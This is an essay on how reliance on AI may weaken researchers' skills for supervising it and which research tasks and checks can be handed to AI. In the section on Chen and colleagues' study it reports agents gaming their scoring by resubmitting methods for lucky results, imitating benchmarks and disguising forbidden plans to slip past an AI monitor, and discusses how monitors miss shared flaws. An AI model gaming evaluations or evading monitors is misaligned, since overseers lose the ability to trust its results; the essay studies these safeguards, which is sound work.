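People can add to an AI's review by working out objections on their own, but only while they still have the skill to do so. Researchers now spend much of their time reading what AI has produced. That reading may be enough to maintain their skills, or they may need to practise without AI. The paradox of supervision depends on which is true, because it assumes that using AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it.

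### Never acquired, lost or not used

Suppose the dummy program in the deception project scores 86 instead of 100, and the researcher in charge approves the experiment anyway. They may never have learned what a control is for. They may have known two years ago to count the stored answers, but no longer think of it. Or they may be able to find the fault today but didn't look, because they trusted the agent's report, which listed no problems.

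Two tests taken without AI, some time apart, could separate these cases. Someone who fails both probably never acquired the skill, and someone who passes the first but fails the second has lost it. Someone who passes both but misses similar errors in daily work has the skill and isn't using it. Few experiments on AI last long enough to include both tests.

Comparing a person's work with and without AI is a poor way to tell whether their skills have faded. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from AI.

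### Learning a new library

The most direct evidence is about skills that people never acquire. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers did two short tasks in Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Half the participants had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible, then took a quiz without AI.

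The quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. It left out writing code, because a search or an AI can quickly correct faulty syntax. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, participants with AI scored 50 percent on average and those without it scored 67 percent. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 of 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Its figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so AI probably reduced learning, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The participants with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

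Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 reported at least seven years of coding experience. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Years of programming apparently didn't make up for less practice with this library.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read code during the tasks, but the group without AI had more errors to fix. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Many errors were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio starts and waits for functions, so fixing those taught people what the quiz would ask. This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so the debugging result is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

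### Does reviewing count as practice?

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants with AI and sorted 24 of them by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
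| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The first and fourth rows are the most relevant to research supervision. In both, the assistant wrote the code, but the people who then questioned it scored more than twice as high as those who didn't. This suggests that people can learn from reviewing work if they try to understand it. Participants who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so spending more time with the code was not enough. The people in the last row also checked a lot, but they left the diagnosis to the assistant.

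These scores can't show that any way of using AI works better than another, because one row has only two people and the largest has seven. Participants also chose their own approach. Someone who already understood this kind of programming would be more likely to ask only about concepts, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway.

The trial measured learning over about an hour, with a quiz minutes after the tasks. It doesn't show what people would remember a month later, or whether experienced programmers lose what they already know. The participants had little reason to learn Trio, since they didn't need it for their jobs and were paid a flat fee. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, which require less participation.

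In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but argues that they may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. If they learn 75 percent as much from each task, they need to do a third more tasks to break even (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). In the trial, saving two minutes out of about 25 would allow only about 9 percent more tasks, though current agents can save far more time. The argument also holds only if people learn something from each task. A researcher who approves ten scripts without understanding them learns no more about debugging than one who approves a single script that way.

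### Logic puzzles with optional help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 participants to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked without help at the beginning and end of the experiment. In between, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to learn the correct position of one object. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right, so participants never had to check it.

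Almost everyone improved between the first test and the last. The group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive AI help gained 1.66, and the group with cheap help gained 1.32. The difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups is significant only at a lenient threshold (one-sided p < 0.10). In the final test, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group. These results are weak evidence that easy access to help slows learning, but they provide no evidence that it destroys existing skill.

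After adjusting for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found that participants who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, though the effect was barely distinguishable from zero (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.246, in standardised units). How often they asked for help did not predict improvement. The link with thinking time may arise because motivated people both think longer and improve more. Still, it fits the trial of Trio, where the people who did some of the thinking themselves also learned more.

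How well people performed with AI help was also a misleading measure of how well they performed without it. When Wu and colleagues predicted final scores from the middle phase, they overestimated the scores of people who had used AI by 0.22 objects per minute and underestimated everyone else's by 0.15. A manager who judges researchers' debugging by the projects they complete with an agent could similarly overestimate how well they debug without one.

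### Years of practice on Codeforces

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study looked for habits that AI use might produce: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

Among active users who were not on the rosters of two major contests that ban AI, those whose habits looked more like AI use had smaller rating gains. A one-standard-deviation difference in these habits went with a gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among users on the rosters, the association was weaker and could be zero. Among finalists in one of these contests who had started in the AI era, those who had shifted further towards such habits were on teams that scored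 somewhat higher without AI (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI replace their practice, leaving those who use it to practise better.

The habits may be a poor measure of AI use. The timing of their change doesn't closely match the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and the change was largest on fairly hard problems, even though AI was most likely to solve easy ones on the first try. The contrast between the two groups also depends on which inactive users Yao excludes. Under the loosest rule, the association is negative for users on the rosters too. Even if Yao's interpretation is right, the result is about slower growth in skill rather than decline, and Codeforces ratings measure only how users perform relative to one another.

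### Losing a skill one already has

Debugging skill doesn't seem to fade after a short break. In *Context-Specific Instruction*, Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025) taught 44 computer science students to find a single planted error in a program. The students had four weekly sessions and a fifth three weeks later, all without AI. Those who practised with instructions written for the particular program found 80 percent of the errors after one session and still 80 percent after the break. The other groups, which had general instructions or none, found 20 to 44 percent after one session.

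Each group had only 11 students, and the fifth session began with a practice task, so they could refresh their memory before the test. They also knew that each program contained exactly one error. A researcher who relies on agents may go much longer without debugging and isn't told how many errors there are.

The evidence on people who have used a skill for years comes from other professions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations they did without AI afterwards. The standard error of this difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

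However, Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Each period lasted only about three months, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI pointing things out. Testing them on images with known adenomas could show whether they had lost the ability to recognise one or were no longer looking as hard.

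Reasoning may fade more than routine skills when AI does the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the plane by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these mental tasks.

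Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots relied on automation, so some of the weaker skills may never have been strong. Weaker pilots might also be more likely to let their minds wander. But if researchers are like these pilots, they may remember how to write a loop long after they stop noticing that 86 is the wrong answer. Monitoring a machine would then keep their reasoning in practice only if they followed what it was doing.

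### Do experts keep what they know?

Some evidence suggests that people keep skills they have learned deeply. The pilots could still fly by hand. Among Codeforces users who started before 2019, habits that looked like AI use had almost no association with later rating gains. Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI during the experiment did better than those who hadn't, so using it may have improved their unassisted work.

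This is reassuring about the skills experts already have, but they also have to learn new ones. More than half the participants in the trial of Trio had at least seven years of experience, and they were still beginners with Trio. An alignment researcher who has debugged training scripts for a decade may never have looked for clues a model could use to recognize a test, such as the file name `scheming_test.py`. If an agent handles every new method from the start, even an experienced researcher may never learn how those methods fail.

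Newcomers have less experience to draw on. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, describes the economist Christian Catalini's worry about a "missing junior loop". Checking work takes experience, and AI is taking over the entry-level tasks that used to provide it. Murray reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16 percent, but this figure doesn't measure whether those who were hired learned less.

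Yao cites a 2019 study by Beane, who found that robotic surgery gave the expert at the console control and left trainees less to do. The usual way of learning surgery stopped working, although some trainees found other ways to practise. Junior researchers could have a similar problem when their supervisor runs the AI agents, because they may see the finished experiment without ever having to repair a broken one.

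People can also take on work they have never learned to judge. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37 percent of the 331 answers described work that had been out of reach or impractical, in some cases because the developer lacked the skills. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. The survey didn't test anyone's judgement, so it doesn't show how common this is.

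AI doesn't always hold beginners back. In the experiment with patent lawyers, junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them scored either well or poorly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some of them learn faster and replaced learning for others. The design of the tool may matter too. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that secondary school students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48 percent higher marks in maths practice but 17 percent lower marks in exams without AI. A tutor that gave hints raised practice marks without lowering exam marks.

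### Statistics, debugging and argument

Of the three skills, a trial has directly measured what people failed to learn when they used AI for only one, debugging.

| Skill | Never acquired | Lost | Intact but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical judgement | Indirect evidence from school maths | Not tested | Some evidence from data analysis |
| Debugging | One trial, over about an hour | Not tested with AI; students kept the skill for three weeks without it | Some evidence from programmers |
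| Judging arguments | Indirect and mixed evidence from patent lawyers | Not tested; pilots' reasoning is a distant comparison | Indirect evidence from general reasoning |

School maths is only a rough guide to statistics, because a student can pass a maths exam without being able to decide whether three training runs are enough. The experiment on predicting which employees would leave is closer to research. The expert who ignored the agent's intermediate steps probably had the skill to check them, but the experiment didn't test anyone again without AI, so it can't show whether using the agent weakened participants' skills.

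In the experiment with planted bugs, some participants admitted to skimming their AI-assisted code, though they may have been able to read it closely. This suggests that people also miss some bugs through lack of effort rather than lack of skill, and training them to debug better would do little about those.

The skill of judging arguments has the least evidence. Drafting a patent involves argument, but a lawyer can draft well without being good at finding a hidden premise in someone else's argument. Yao also mentions experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and grew more confident even when the AI was wrong. This suggests that people may not use the judgement they have, but it doesn't show whether that judgement declines after a year of relying on AI. A researcher might not notice a decline, because an unsound safety argument can look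 convincing until someone finds the flaw, whereas broken code often produces an error message eventually.

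## Which work and which checks can be handed to AI?

Losing a skill matters little when AI can do the work and something else can catch the mistakes. People who use AI every day have already had to guess which tasks meet both conditions. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, about which tasks they gave to Claude and which they kept.

### What Anthropic's staff delegated

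The respondents mostly gave Claude tasks that were self-contained or easy to check, and tasks where poor code would do little harm. They also gave it work that bored them. They did the high-level planning themselves, and made the design decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organisation. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work, although some may have taken this to mean no checking at all and others light checking.

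Some of these habits conflict. Several people used Claude for things they knew little about, as long as the problem seemed simple. One relied on it for Git and Linux because they didn't know either very well. But someone who doesn't know a tool may also misjudge how simple the problem is. A security engineer described a solution from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, like something a talented junior engineer would propose, and an inexperienced user would not have recognised the danger.

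One person gave research code and throwaway debugging code straight to Claude. This makes sense at a company whose customers never see that code. But in the deception project, the research script counts the false claims, so a bug in it can change the conclusion.

The answers were not anonymous, and people enthusiastic about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also old, from when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the best models. A year later, Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development as led by AI. That figure and the survey's 0 to 20 percent measure different things, but the survey's range is probably too low for current models. Interviewees already expected the boundary to move. In the six months before the survey, the share of Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning had risen from 1 to 10 percent.

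### Ten alignment failures and a score

The strongest case for delegating more comes from Chen and colleagues. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer a harmful request). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, wrote down a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and then tried again.

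The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has closed 80 percent of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them together before taking a root. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53 percent but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't win by improving on only some of the benchmarks.

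The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Chen and colleagues then used a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the top method beat the original model on it for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and to almost all of the longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failures.

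Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones.

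They also gave 30 groups of agents a human starting idea and let 30 other groups choose their own. Both sets did about equally well. This suggests that people can leave the choice of a starting point to AI when a good score exists. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same survey of published research.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 could target the audit directly, while Anthropic's training presumably had wider aims, so the two versions may differ more than their audit results do.

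Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research where progress can't be scored well. Their benchmarks are proxies for how a model behaves in use, and the team didn't test whether the improvements last through much more training. They also say that researchers at leading AI companies might have come up with stronger ideas than their 28 participants.

### What the people still did

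People chose the failures and the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 answers from a model. They checked that the labels were correct, that the benchmark added something to the others, that the model was showing the bad behaviour rather than misunderstanding the test, and that the test ran fast enough. Reading 25 examples finds common faults but can miss rarer ones. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, there is a 28 percent chance that all 25 in the sample are correct (0.95²⁵).

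People also designed the safeguards. They stored the held-out data under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read. Each agent had to describe its method before it saw the result and couldn't change the description later. An AI monitor rejected code that used benchmark data or text from a more powerful model, and another compared the code with the agent's description.

One automatic safeguard was weak. It rejected a method only if the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or instruction-following fell so far that the 95 percent confidence intervals before and after training didn't overlap, so a drop of about 11 points could pass. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the check approved them all.

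If the methods did no harm, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times (1/2¹⁰). The ten methods used only five starting models, so the results aren't fully independent. Even counting only five independent falls, the chance is about 3 percent. Checking one method at a time can't reveal this pattern, but a person can find it by looking at the ten results together.

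### Attempts to cheat

Another AI monitor reviewed all 1,601 of the agents' attempts, and Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a better score by chance. In 10, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it disguised a forbidden plan to get past the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became the method that Chen and colleagues reported.

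This is reassuring about the reported results, but the 39 attempts are only those the monitor caught. If it missed half, the true rate would be almost 5 percent. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent could pick favourable runs or tamper with the scoring.

One agent described resubmitting a method as "replication". Replication normally exposes a lucky score, but submitting the same method repeatedly and keeping the best score hides it. The monitor could count this as cheating only because someone had understood the difference.

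### AI critics

In this study, AI did most of the checking as well as the research. Checking all 1,601 methods at half an hour each would have taken a person about 800 hours. A less drastic option is to have an AI critic point out possible flaws and a person confirm them, which is easier than finding them.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, used GPT-6 Astra this way. They told it which step in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper they suspected and asked it to compare that step with the computer-checked version. In under four minutes, it reported that the two versions made different assumptions and gave the page and the lines of code. The mathematicians then checked both versions by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. Because they had told the model where to look, the example shows that a critic can pin down a flaw for an expert who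 already suspects a particular step, but not that it would have found the flaw alone.

An AI critic doesn't necessarily help people find more errors. In the closest experiment, by Brodeur and colleagues, teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer major errors than teams without AI. ChatGPT was a general assistant rather than a critic built to list flaws, so a current critic might well help, but the result is a reason not to assume that it will.

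A critic also raises false alarms. Given logs and code, the AI auditor tested by Luo and colleagues caught 67 percent of selective reporting cases. If half of the projects were clean, its overall accuracy of 70 percent implies that it wrongly flagged about 27 percent of the clean ones. In the invented group with 200 results, 20 of them flawed, these rates would produce about 13 correct flags and 49 false ones. Checking 62 flags is less work than checking 200 results, but the person must be able to tell which 13 are correct, and about 7 flawed results would not be flagged.

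Sometimes only an expert can tell whether an AI critic is right. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's new mathematical results. The model called the result "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell whether this is a correct warning or a false alarm.

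*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) recommends that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see anyone else's. The same rule would help keep a person's review independent of an AI critic's.

### What a second model adds

A second model can catch mistakes even if it is a copy of the first. In the shadow evaluation, the main agent caught its subagents' invented results even though it ran on the same model. A reviewer can find an invented number by checking the report against the log, and it doesn't need to be smarter than the agent that wrote the report to do this.

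A copy of a model is much less useful as a checker when the mistake comes from an assumption both models share. If an agent's grading script counts an empty answer as honest, a copy of the agent may make the same assumption and approve the script. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents and the monitor that approved their code were all Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor was well suited to spotting forbidden data, because people had written the rule down, but less suited to spotting a flaw that neither the rules nor the model's training covered.

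Several different models can catch more errors than one, but they can all miss the same ones. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best AI system found 71 errors and the others found 22 more, but every system missed the same seven deletions.

Before relying on a second reviewer, a team can measure how many of the first reviewer's missed errors it catches. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted errors. A second reviewer that catches 16 of those 20 adds a lot, while one that catches only 2 adds almost nothing, even if its overall score is excellent. The test covers only errors that somebody thought to plant, so it will probably make the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

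An AI's approval is also easier to interpret if the AI states what it checked. Zong and Zhang propose labels for checks that range from verifying a single claim, through running the paper's code, to repeating the study with new data. An agent can easily run the code for every paper, but a successful run shows only that the code produces the reported outputs, so readers shouldn't take it as approval of the conclusion.

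Zong and Zhang think people will have to stay involved even if AI becomes a much better checker, because people and institutions must take responsibility for what enters the scientific record. Their argument is about accountability rather than accuracy, but it also matters in practice, because a person who signs a report without being able to question the evidence can't do much to correct it.

### What a proof checker settles

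A formal proof seems to avoid all these problems. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. If Lean accepts a proof, it hardly matters who wrote it or whether the author was trying to deceive.

Lean checks a proof of a formal statement, but that statement may not match what someone meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts any list of numbers, and writes the statement "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Lean would accept a valid proof of this, so someone who understands the problem has to notice that the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

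Bastounis and colleagues describe another gap, which is that a formal proof may not follow the written one even when the formal statement is right. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the claimed factorization gives −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Lean had confirmed the theorem through a different proof, so anyone who took this as approval of the written one would be wrong.

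Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. To control the size of one function, a step in the paper needs four extra derivatives of another function. The closest step in Lean needs five, so it is weaker because it assumes more. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative version elsewhere can't cite the Lean check to support it.

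They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than deciding whether any given program halts. As with the halting problem, this rules out a method that always works but has little bearing on ordinary cases, where an author can often rewrite an ambiguous sentence.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows how much these checks cover in practice. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

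The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. One of the withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The three withdrawals are 0.4 percent of the release, but they reflect only the errors found within a day, so the share of manuscripts with serious errors could be much higher.

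The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Others have had trouble deciding what to read. Kevin Buzzard, who works on number theory and formal proof, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). According to the Information Age article, a senior colleague of the writer's found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

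Months earlier, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten research-level problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Mathematics is probably the field where people can delegate the most checking, but more than half of the October results still needed an expert to read the proof. Even for the rest, people had to judge whether the formal statement was the right one and whether the result was worth knowing.

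### When delegation is safe

We can estimate the expected loss from delegating a task by multiplying the chance that the AI gets it wrong, the chance that the test misses the mistake, and the damage done before somebody notices. Suppose an agent gets 1 task in 10 wrong and the test misses half of the mistakes, so 1 task in 20 has an undetected error. If the task is drawing a chart and a bad chart wastes 20 minutes, the expected loss is one minute per chart. If the task is designing a benchmark and a bad benchmark spoils 40 later projects of 100 hours each, the expected loss is 200 hours per benchmark.

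This suggests four conditions for safe delegation:

- an independent test exists, meaning one that the agent can't change and that doesn't rest on the agent's own assumptions;
- a failure shows early, before other work depends on the result;
- the harm from an undetected error is small;
- someone could notice if the test itself were failing.

A task doesn't have to meet all of them equally well. If a chart is only for the researcher's own use, it hardly needs a test. But unless someone could notice when a test isn't working, nobody knows how many mistakes it misses, and the estimate above is a guess. The calculation also works badly for rare disasters, because the average harm can be low even when one mistake could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

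The table applies the conditions to six common tasks.

| Task | Independent test | When errors show | Harm | Noticing a failing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The programming language rejects the code | At once | Small | Easy |
| Plotting | Comparing a few points with the data | When someone reads the plot | Usually small | Easy |
| Literature search | Opening the papers found; no list of those missed | Sometimes after publication | Moderate | Needs knowledge of the field |
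| Hyperparameter search | A score on fresh data | After one new run | Moderate | Needs statistical judgement |
| Evaluation design | Rarely any | Late or never | Large | Needs an expert |
| Write-up | Records for the numbers, none for the conclusion | When others rely on it | Moderate to large | Needs an expert |

Researchers can leave syntax entirely to AI, but a command with correct syntax can still do the wrong thing, and the programming language won't reject it.

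Plotting is almost as safe to hand to AI, provided someone checks the axes. If the count of false claims falls from 30 to 24 and the vertical axis starts at 20, the second bar is 60 percent shorter than the first, although the count fell by only 20 percent.

AI is good at finding papers, and a researcher can open each one to confirm that it exists and is relevant. But people can draw the wrong conclusion from the search. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager announced GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a well-known list, when it had found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the list, explained that "open" on the list means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

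The opposite mistake is to conclude that no earlier work exists because the search found none. A researcher can test the search by listing ten relevant papers they already know and counting how many the search finds, though someone new to the field couldn't write that list. If the search finds eight, it may well miss more than a fifth of the other relevant papers, because papers that people know tend to be easier to find.

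Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as how large a step the model takes after each batch of examples. Searching for good ones is tedious and the results are easy to score, so the work suits an agent. The researcher has to keep the agent from accessing the test data, score the best settings once on fresh data, and tune the baseline with a comparable search. If the agent keeps logs, a second AI can check whether the agent followed these rules.

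Evaluation design meets the conditions worst. Researchers usually have no independent way to tell whether a test of honesty measures honesty, and every project that uses a bad test inherits its flaw. AI can still write candidate questions, run them on several models and look for duplicates. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI could also turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. Somebody would then have to read the questions and answers, as Chen and colleagues did with their own benchmarks, and decide whether the test brings out the failure.

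A write-up needs both easy and hard checks. A script can compare every number with the logs, and an agent can confirm that each reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it. But deciding how strongly to word a conclusion takes judgement. Chen and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that their agents reduced the failures "while preserving general capability", but in the web version they write "largely preserving". The second wording is more accurate because instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, and a reader needs to know those results to see that.
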